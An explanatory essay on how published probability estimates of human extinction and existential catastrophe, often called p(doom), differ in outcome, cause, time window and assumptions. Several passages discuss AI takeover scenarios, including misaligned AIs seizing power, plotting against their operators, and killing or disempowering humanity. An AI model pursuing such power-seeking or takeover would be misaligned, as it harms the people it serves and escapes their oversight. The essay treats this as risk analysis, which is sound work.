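# Comparing personal probability estimates of extinction and irreversible catastrophe

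## What these estimates are and why they are hard to test

Scientists, philosophers, forecasters and company executives have published personal probabilities that humanity will die out or suffer an irreversible catastrophe. Most of the recent figures concern artificial intelligence (AI), but Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites AI estimates ranging from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta.

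People use these numbers to decide which risks to study, what careers to take up and which policies to support. Beard and colleagues argue that nobody can prioritize risks, or trade one off against another, without quantifying them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) feed experts' published guesses into a model of growth under the threat of extinction. Bates calculated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for an essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously make existential risk from AI a top priority for society, but they argue that governments should not rely on any such estimate.

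### Credence

These estimates are credences. A credence is how likely a person thinks an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, given what that person knows. A frequency instead measures how often something happens, such as the number of house fires per thousand houses per year. Frequencies are a poor measure of how likely a one-time event is. A coin tossed only once comes up heads in either 0% or 100% of its tosses, whether or not it is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this the problem of the single case. Credences avoid it because a person can be 60% confident that a candidate will win a particular election without imagining a long run of elections.

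The classic definition of credence uses bets. A person's credence in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, so someone with a credence of 10% thinks ten pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound. This test fails for the end of the world because the winner could never spend the winnings. According to the encyclopedia, a man in Britain placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. His stake tells us little about how likely he thought that was. Philosophers usually repair the definition by asking what price the person would regard as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. This preserves the concept but doesn't provide a way to measure credence, so a published 10% is a self-report with no stake behind it.

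Logic puts some limits on the probabilities a person can report. Nobody can consistently give 10% to extinction by 2100 and 5% to extinction by 2150, because the second period contains the first. A bettor could make a certain profit by selling that person a bet on the first at 10% and buying a bet on the second at 5%. But someone could estimate 0.01% or 99% and still satisfy every rule of probability. To find out which of two consistent people is the better guide, one has to compare their estimates with what happens.

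### How forecasters normally get a score

With weather or elections, the comparison is a matter of waiting. The simplest check is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gave 30%, did about 30% happen? A second check is the score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised at the US Weather Bureau. He was worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, forecasting something other than what they believed because it would earn a better mark. In its commonest modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

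$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every morning gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry one, which averages to 0.21. A second forecaster who rules out rain every morning is right on seven days but does worse, at 0.30. A third says 80% on wet days and 10% on dry ones, and scores 0.019. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, although the third scores best (rain fell on all of the third forecaster's 80% days, when it should have fallen on four in five). The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones, which calibration alone does not measure. Brier's original version counts the "rain" and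 "no rain" probabilities separately, which doubles every figure. On that scale the constant 30% gets 0.42, while the forecaster whose ten real forecasts Brier tabulated got 0.19.

The score also addresses Brier's worry, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a worse score from reporting any other number. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

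### Why the check fails for extinction

Now take someone who gives a 10% chance to human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, the score on this question is 0.1² = 0.01. If humanity dies out, the score is 0.81, and there is nobody to write it down. Another person who said 1% gets 0.0001 in the case of survival, and a third who said 0% gets a perfect zero. In every future that has a scorekeeper in it, the lowest number wins. So the rule that made honesty the best policy for rain now makes 0% the best answer whatever the forecaster believes. (A collapse or a permanent loss of control might leave survivors who could in principle do the scoring. It would probably not be their first concern.)

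Estimates of human extinction could be checked against only one outcome, even if someone were left to check them. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims do not allow experimental verification, "at least not more than once". One outcome hardly separates a person who said 10% from a person who said 1%, because both thought survival was more likely.

Survival is weak evidence about how likely extinction was. Someone might give even chances to two hypotheses, that the risk of extinction is 10% per century and that it is 0.1% per century. If humanity then survives a century, that outcome had a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.999 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis falls from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

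The much longer record of human survival has its own defect, which Beard and colleagues describe as *anthropic shadow*. If an extinction-level event had struck in the past, no one would be around to study the record, so observers will always find that they have survived, even if their survival was very unlikely. The argument has less force for smaller disasters, which leave witnesses, and this is one reason some researchers count near misses as well as catastrophes.

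A forecaster with no record of an event might look at similar events, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. The approach can work even for disasters nobody has seen, such as large asteroid impacts, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that case because it concerns a purely physical system. They find no adequate reference class for extinction through AI, since candidates such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution do not bear on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Even in better-studied fields, having a model does not settle the probability. Beard and colleagues cite two assessments of the risk that research on modified influenza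 viruses causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, yet their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting record on other questions cannot stand in for the missing record on extinction and irreversible catastrophe. Their first reason, which is hard to dispute, is that skill at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting an event unlike any election. Their second reason is a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A judge would need on the order of a trillion Brier-scored forecasts from each of them to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is impossible to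 detect.

"Impossible" is too strong, and "far beyond any record that exists" would be more accurate. Most of the trillion comes from chance differences in which questions F and G drew. If they answer the same questions, as entrants in a tournament do, a rough calculation reduces the number to something like a hundred thousand, of which only about a thousand concern events below 1%. Nobody has a record like that either, and it would still be about matters other than extinction, so the practical conclusion stands.

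*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, because it is more sensitive than the Brier score at low probabilities. If a rare event fails to occur, forecasts of 1% and one in a million differ by 0.0001 on the Brier score and by about 0.01 on the logarithmic score. If the event does occur, a forecaster who said 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later score can offset. Neither rule helps with a question that resolves in 2100 or leaves no one to resolve it, so researchers have also turned to substitutes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), most of the prize money went to things like persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other people's forecasts, according to *The Extinction Tournament*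 on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor call these subjective estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Beard and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people who offer a subjective probability owe others their reasons, which others can then challenge. Either way, the estimates won't be scored to show who was right. Readers can only compare people's estimates with one another, and to do that they need to know what question each person was answering.

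### "p(doom)" and the parts of an estimate

People in the AI debate usually call these numbers *p(doom)*, with "p" standing for probability. The expression goes back at least to a 2009 comment on the online forum LessWrong and became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. It has no agreed definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

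Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists things that people mean by it:

- AI kills us within 5 to 10 years;
- AI kills us within 80 to 200 years;
- we die shortly after AGI arrives, given that it does (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the work people can);
- we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it does (AI far more capable than any human).

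He adds "like 10 other things". The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills us, and some people count nuclear war or climate change as well. King, who would rather see the term dropped, points out that arguments relevant to one of these meanings can be irrelevant to another. Someone who is sure that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never amount to AGI has good reason to give the first item a low number but no reason to do the same for the last.

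To say which question a number answers, an estimate needs five parts:

1. The outcome. It may be extinction, meaning that no humans are left alive, or disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It may also be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction and more besides.
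2. The causes counted, whether AI alone or every cause together.
3. The time window, the period within which the catastrophe must happen, or begin, for the estimate to count it.
4. The conditions assumed, for instance that AGI arrives, or that people go on working to reduce the risk about as hard as they do today.
5. Whether the number is the person's own impression or their final view, after allowing for the fact that other informed people disagree.

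Careful writers also get these parts wrong. Growiec and Prettner report Ord's figure of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome, over the next hundred years, which is a longer window. They also list the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. In a question session in June 2024, Hinton said his own impression was more than 50%, but his view with everything considered was 10–20%.

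People who give the same number can disagree widely about the risk from AI. In an invented example, Ingrid and Paul both say 10%. Ingrid means the chance that no humans are left in 2100, whatever the cause. Nearly all of her worry is about engineered pandemics, and she puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by then at 0.5%. Paul means the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years of AGI, if AGI arrives, and he is 90% sure that it will arrive by 2080. His estimates therefore imply at least a 9% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100, which is at least eighteen times Ingrid's figure.

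Two people with the same beliefs can report different estimates. Suppose Hana and Owen both think there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a further 45% chance that by then it has permanently disempowered surviving humans. Hana reports 5%, the chance of extinction alone, and Owen reports 50%, the chance of either outcome.

A commenter on King's post extends the second kind of case. Alice and Bob both expect disempowerment, and neither expects AI to kill everyone, but Alice says 90% and Bob says 5%. Bob thinks disempowerment is very likely and accepts it in exchange for having AI, but Alice concludes that he thinks it is unlikely. Because they argue over the numbers, they don't discover their serious disagreement, which is about whether having AI is worth being disempowered.

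Actual comparisons tend to be harder to interpret than these because several things differ at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment caused by AI. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, answered more than two years after the researchers, and ticked a band, whereas the researchers typed a number. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which changes the fourth part of the estimate, the conditions assumed. We cannot tell from the two medians alone how much of the gap this change explains.

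## Which outcome and which causes the number covers

Hana and Owen differed only in whether they counted disempowerment. Published estimates cover a wider range of outcomes, from the death of a tenth of humanity to a pleasant future that falls far short of what was possible. People also differ in which causes they count.

### From mass death to lost potential

The simplest outcome to define is mass death above some threshold. The organisers of the XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is about 800 million people at today's population. Humanity could recover from such a loss, so it is not irreversible in itself, although it might lead to something that is. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than about 5,000 survivors, which is slightly wider than the literal meaning.

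Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, notes that Ord counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes. In an *unrecoverable collapse*, humans survive but never rebuild civilisation. In an *unrecoverable dystopia*, civilisation lasts but can't escape a terrible form.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His definition resembles Ord's but concerns the potential of intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. If humans died out and the AIs they built went on to live extremely worthwhile lives, that would be human extinction, but it might not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

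It is also unclear how much of humanity's potential must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but says the greater part of that potential must be gone, with very little remaining. Rob Bensinger, who surveyed AI risk researchers in 2021, would count the loss of 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach. Another participant in these debates counts only losses above about 99.999%, because a future with 1% of the possible value could still be astonishingly good. These three could agree on how likely each possible future is and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

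*Disempowerment* covers humans losing control of their future, whether or not they live well afterwards. *AI takeover* is usually narrower. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses it to mean misaligned AIs (roughly, AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where AIs acquire power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. People who gradually sold control of the economy to AIs might therefore be disempowered without a takeover.

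The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, wanted a definition that would work in a forecasting question. According to Jhrosenberg, who explained the choice on the researchers' behalf, they first tried to stay close to Ord's wording. They gave up because they could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Instead they defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, where a collapse means that, starting before 2100, either:

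- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years; or
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years.

World GDP was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99% and never recover. This definition is precise, but it excludes most dystopias, such as a rich global dictatorship that lasts forever, or a world where AIs run an enormous economy and eight billion humans have no say in it.

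### What one estimate implies about another

If one outcome lies entirely inside another, the wider outcome is at least as likely as the narrower one. For example:

$$P(\text{extinction}) \le P(\text{extinction or disempowerment})$$

Someone who gives 25% to "extinction or disempowerment" could give anything from 0% to 25% to extinction alone, because their estimate of the wider outcome is only an upper bound on their estimate of the narrower one. Similarly, a person's estimate of extinction is only a lower bound on their estimate of any outcome that includes it.

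The probability of a narrow outcome is a lower bound on the probability of any broader outcome that includes it, but that bound can be almost useless. One questioner understood Joshua Achiam of OpenAI to put the chance that misaligned AGI kills all humans by 2032 at about one in a million. That figure is restricted by cause, death toll and date, so by itself it does not show how likely Achiam thinks AI is to kill billions of people, or to take control without killing many.

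Readers often treat the upper bound as the estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) opens by describing how researchers calculate the risk of human extinction. The next sentence gives odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", but for "AI catastrophe". A reader could easily apply those numbers to extinction, although some of the people who gave them were estimating a wider range of outcomes.

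To get from the wider outcome to the narrower one, we need to know how likely the narrower one is if the wider one happens:

$$P(\text{narrow}) = P(\text{wide}) \times P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{wide})$$

One estimate sets a limit on another only if one outcome includes the other. A disaster that left 4,000 people who eventually rebuilt civilisation would count as extinction in the XPT but not as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, so neither of those estimates sets a limit on the other.

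### Did respondents notice the nuclear threshold?

The inclusion rule also applies to thresholds. A nuclear war that kills 800 million people has also killed 10 million, so a death toll of at least 10 million must be at least as likely as one of at least 800 million. Two studies allow a rough check of whether forecasters' answers follow this rule.

A study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network defined a nuclear catastrophe as one causing more than 10 million deaths. The median expert gave it a 5% chance by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The XPT organisers used a much higher threshold. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, they asked whether nuclear weapons would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. A war that destroyed a few large cities could kill more than 10 million people, but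 the deaths of everyone in the United States and Russia alone would not reach 10% of humanity.

Yet the median superforecaster in the XPT gave 1.8% to the 10% threshold by 2050, which is higher than the 1% that the other superforecasters gave to the 10-million threshold by 2045. The five extra years can't explain much of the difference, and the two answers would be hard to reconcile if one person had given both.

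One published comparison of these studies reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its author took the XPT superforecasters' figure to be 0.01%, and reasoned that an event with about a hundred times as many deaths could well be a hundred times less likely. But 0.01% was the superforecasters' median for nuclear *extinction* by 2050, so the comparison seems to have confused two of the outcomes it was meant to distinguish.

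The numbers suggest scope neglect, meaning that respondents paid little attention to the threshold, but don't prove it. The two groups were made up of different people, and the XPT took place in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when nuclear war may have seemed more likely. When the same people answered questions about both catastrophe and extinction, they gave extinction a lower probability. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives XPT medians for total risk by 2100 of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among experts, and 9% and 1% among superforecasters. I guess that people rank the two outcomes correctly when they see both, but think of a threshold seen alone as "a terrible nuclear war". Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of one group the 10-million question and the other half the 10% question.

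### From AI takeover to extinction

Estimates of AI takeover are easier to convert because some people have also estimated what happens afterwards. In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. His colleague Greenblatt thinks extinction is about 25% likely if AIs take over. Multiplying the two gives:

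$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09$$

Greenblatt's 25% comes from three routes to extinction. The largest is industrial expansion. AIs with all the power might build so much that they boil the oceans or take the planet apart, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had a reason to prevent it. But according to Redwood Research's notes, keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, so even a weak reason could be enough. Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably have one, perhaps because they care slightly about humans or because someone else compensates them for it. He gives extinction through industrial expansion about 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people, and about 5% for extinction through the takeover itself if industrial expansion has not already caused it. The total is a little under 25%, and he rounds it up.

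He also expects about half of everyone alive to die. This is consistent with the 25%, because many people could die in the takeovers that humanity survives. He puts the average share of people killed in those cases at about 35%:

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Here, "50%" is the expected share of people who die, not the probability that most people die or that humanity goes extinct.

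Greenblatt counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years, so the 9% product is the chance that AIs take over by about 2036 and that humanity dies out as a result before about 2336. Someone in the discussion had asked Shlegeris for his probability of extinction in the next ten years. The product implies only that extinction through takeover in that period has at most a 9% chance. It also leaves out later takeovers and any extinction that happens without one, so it isn't the total risk of extinction from AI.

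The other problem is that the two factors come from different people. The multiplication rule combines one person's beliefs, so Greenblatt's 25% would have to apply to the takeovers that Shlegeris has in mind. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes, so this is a better match than most. But he was thinking of takeovers within ten years, which might involve weaker AIs than later takeovers would. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would probably have to kill more people to win, so the chance of extinction could be higher for early takeovers than for takeovers in general.

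The result depends heavily on the second factor, the chance of extinction given a takeover. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. If AIs that don't care would let everyone die, this reader's view implies that extinction after a takeover is about 85–90% likely. With the chance of takeover still at 35%, the chance of a takeover that leads to extinction rises from 9% to about 30%.

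### One person, several numbers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Bankless* in 2023 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and something closer to a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Al-Sibai used the lower figure in the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, while the headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* had 50%. Someone who read both headlines could reasonably have thought that Christiano had changed his mind.

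He then published a set of estimates to clear up the confusion. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most" means more than half.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| of which: by AI that humans build | 15% |
| of which: by smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| of which: because of AI takeover | 11% |
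| of which: for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 22% chance of takeover and the 20% chance of mass death both include the 11% chance of both happening, so the chance of at least one is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. The other 15 points of the 46% come from failures such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy with new technology.

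Even this list has no separate number for extinction. When asked, Christiano said that for deaths unrelated to takeover he had implicitly treated "most humans die" and "extinction" as about equally likely, which he called imprecise. His 20% is therefore an upper bound on his probability of extinction in those ten years. He also warned that his answers change from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

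When people estimate the probability of both doom and extinction, the ratio of the two numbers can show a disagreement that their doom estimates alone do not. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If all of that extinction counts as doom, it makes up at least three quarters of his p(doom). A critic of this estimate gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of about one sixth. The critic's p(doom) is much higher than Buterin's, but their estimates for extinction by 2050 are close.

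Some people expect futures that don't fit any list of outcomes. One commenter on Christiano's estimates gave 31% to doom, 36% to things turning out fine and 33% to something that fits neither category well. If the futures in that last third were also bad, 31% would greatly understate the chance that things go badly.

### How bad is disempowerment?

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or more.

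Several comments show that respondents understood "permanent human disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures where humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded futures where humans had deliberately put successors in charge. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was quite likely but might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their own time even today.

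If humans handed the world over to AIs that share many of their values, a respondent who took "disempowerment" literally would count that outcome, but the respondent who counted only the loss of human values would not. If both thought this future had a 30% chance and agreed about everything else, their answers would differ by 30 percentage points. The question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers had limited disempowerment to cases "similarly severe" to extinction, but the summit organisers' question had no such limit.

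People can also drop the label when they repeat the result. At least one later comparison of estimates reported the summit's 25% as the median probability of human extinction.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, argues that a person can have a low p(doom) and still give disempowerment a high probability. His example is a future where superintelligent AIs leave humanity the Solar System and keep nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. Many people wouldn't call this doom, since humans go on living and may live well. Nesov thinks it is clearly an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity has permanently lost almost everything it might have had. Someone could therefore report a p(doom) of 20% while believing existential catastrophe is 90–98% likely.

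Nesov suspects that this ambiguity sometimes makes a position look more defensible than it is. A low p(doom) is easier to argue for than a low probability of existential catastrophe, and listeners may not notice which one the speaker has defended. His example is Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0–10% in an interview, a fairly unusual claim in Nesov's view if Mann meant it in Bostrom's sense. The reverse can also happen, when someone announces a very high p(doom) but gives actual extinction only a moderate probability, such as 50%.

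Critics replied that losing galaxies nobody has ever visited is nothing like the death of everyone alive. Most people judge the future by comparison with the present, and they hear "existential" as a threat to existence. This seems right to me as a point about ordinary language, and it is a good reason to explain the term "existential risk" when applying it to Nesov's example. But their objection also supports his main point, that two people can use the same word for very different sets of futures.

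Another critic thought that an AI which takes over the universe but carefully spares humanity would be "threading an incredibly fine needle". If so, nearly every takeover ends in extinction and the choice of definition hardly matters. Nesov answered that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on the speaker's forecast, because people with different forecasts need to talk to each other. The gap between takeover and extinction is also large in some forecasts, such as Greenblatt's, in which three quarters of takeovers leave survivors.

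Some people questioned whether Nesov's example is a catastrophe at all. One argued that AIs that choose to spare humanity can't have completely alien values, and so would probably do broadly good things with the rest of the universe. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life from Earth, so those AIs might be fulfilling that life's potential. Another person said that AIs would probably look after the universe better than humans would, and that they worried about doom but mostly not about existential risk in Nesov's sense. This disagreement is about values, so people could agree on what will happen and still disagree about the probability of existential catastrophe. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) also distinguishes AI control from catastrophe. Using rough comparisons with past events, he considers AGI control over the world much more likely than extinction, and he places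 existential risk somewhere between the two.

Nesov shows that a low p(doom) can accompany a high chance of disempowerment, but not how often it does. An informal online poll provides a little evidence. It asked people for the mildest outcome they would call doom, and about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass death if AGI arrives, and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass death. That person's p(doom) is 15% on the majority's definition and 75% if disempowerment counts. A poll of 21 volunteers can show that some people hold such views, but not how common they are.

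Nesov proposes that people state their view on permanent disempowerment. This matters less for extreme estimates. A person who gives 95% to extinction has at most 5% left for every other outcome. A person who gives 2% to existential catastrophe on Ord's definition can't give more than 2% to extinction. An estimate between these extremes is compatible with a wide range of probabilities for the other outcomes.

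### Asking about lost value

In May 2021, Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. His main questions avoided the words "doom" and "extinction" and asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One question gave the cause as humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and the other gave it as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

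He left "drastically" undefined because he thought that failures with advanced AI would almost always destroy nearly all of the future's value, so that the exact threshold wouldn't matter. Several respondents found the question ambiguous all the same. One wondered whether it covered a wonderful future that could have been far better still, or only something like the destruction of the world, and tried to split the difference. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading that left out some "somewhat vacuous" ways for it to come true. For example, humanity might miss the best futures simply because it never built AI capable enough to reach them. A third gave 56% but would have said 38% on the literal wording. Nobody's expectations about the future had to change for these numbers to move. (Bensinger later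 said that he would probably include a numerical threshold if he ran the survey again.)

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander once listed this survey's result among estimates of extinction, but the future could lose most of its potential value even with billions of people still alive.

The inclusion rule only limits what one person, or one group that answers both questions, can consistently say, so it would also be a mistake to use it to compare Bensinger's respondents with other people. A separate survey from about the same time asked 75 researchers about existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and explicitly included misuse of AI. One of its organisers thought that the wider range of causes should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, both lower than for his question about AI systems not doing what people wanted. The respondents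 were mostly different people, with far fewer from MIRI, and the organisers collected their answers in a different way.

### Which causes count

Ord gives a probability of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Aird points out that Ord does not spell out which dangers this phrase covers, and lists five candidates:

1. AI systems that aren't trying to follow their operators' instructions or values, such as a system that plots to seize power.
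2. AI systems that are trying to do so, but make a catastrophic mistake.
3. AI systems that successfully serve their operators at the expense of everyone else, for instance by helping someone seize power.
4. AI systems that serve what humanity believes it values, when this differs from what it truly values or would value after reflection.
5. AI systems that pursue no goals of their own but create danger as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

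Ord mostly discusses AI systems that seize control. He also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI, and deliberate misuse, but calls these "other threats", which leaves it unclear whether they are part of the 1 in 10. Aird sees three possibilities: the estimate may cover all five dangers, it may cover only some because Ord thinks the rest are negligible, or it may cover only some while the rest are serious but have no number. I find the second the hardest to believe, because Ord's table includes a risk as small as one in a billion, so a danger would have to be tiny for him to ignore it. If the third is right, 1 in 10 is only a lower bound on the risk Ord sees from AI. Aird tentatively thinks at least the first four dangers could contribute substantially.

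Which causes are counted can make a large difference to the estimate. One writer on AI risk defines p(doom) as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. The same writer gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two don't overlap, the writer's total for AI is around 10%, about four times the stated p(doom).

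Some catastrophes have more than one cause. Christiano thinks AI could speed up technological change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards, such as a war with new weapons. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI". But the organisers of the survey of 75 researchers counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Under their rule, extinction caused by such a war would probably count as an AI catastrophe. An engineered pandemic that better AI could have stopped might also count.

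Overlapping causes create a problem for anyone who adds up risks. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to existential catastrophes in which AI plays an essential part and 4% to those that happen through nuclear war. Suppose also that 3 percentage points of each are the same wars, which start because an AI warning system makes a mistake. The chance of a catastrophe from either cause is then

$$10\% + 4\% - 3\% = 11\%$$

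rather than 14%. If another forecaster with the same beliefs files those wars under "nuclear" alone, that forecaster will report 7% for AI. Both methods are reasonable, but comparing 10% with 7% would suggest a disagreement about AI that doesn't exist.

The organisers of the 2026 summit avoided this problem by not naming a cause. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and said most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. The summit's median of 25% is therefore only an upper bound on the median the same people would have given for AI alone.

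## By what date, and how to convert between time windows

A 5% chance of extinction within ten years would be an emergency. A 5% chance that humanity ever dies out would be remarkably good news, since the Earth itself won't stay habitable forever. Published estimates use four kinds of time window:

- A fixed end date. The XPT asked about extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100.
- A rolling window, such as Ord's "next 100 years". Its end moves forward each time somebody asks the question.
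- No limit. The question that produced the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023 had no date, so it covered all of future time.
- A window that starts at an event. Christiano's estimates of mass death run for ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that happens.

It is easy to confuse one kind of time window with another. Ord published his estimates in 2020, and Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results on AI with the Forecasting Research Institute, treats Ord's window as ending in 2120. But McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives Ord's 10% for AI as a probability for the 21st century, which had only 80 years left in 2020.

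A date also needs a rule about whether the catastrophe must be complete by then or only under way. The XPT counted extinction only if the population had fallen below 5,000 by the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe required a collapse to start before 2100 and then last a million years. If AIs take permanent control in 2095 and the last humans die in 2120, humanity has been disempowered by 2100 but is not yet extinct. The rule makes little difference for an asteroid impact, but a large one to someone who expects humans to lose control first and die out generations later, as Greenblatt's 300-year allowance permits.

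### If the risk is the same every year

The simplest way to convert between windows is to assume a constant hazard rate. If the hazard is $h$ per year, the chance of a catastrophe within $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

and a published probability for one window gives the hazard:

$$h = -\frac{\ln(1 - P(T))}{T}$$

Ord's total of one in six for a century gives $h = -\ln(5/6)/100$, or about 0.18% a year. The first formula then gives 1.8% for a decade and 8.7% for 50 years. The 50-year figure is slightly more than half of one in six because the second half-century adds risk only if humanity has survived the first. Simple division is nearly as good for small probabilities but not for large ones. Someone who gives 90% to a century should give 68% to 50 years, whereas division would give 45%.

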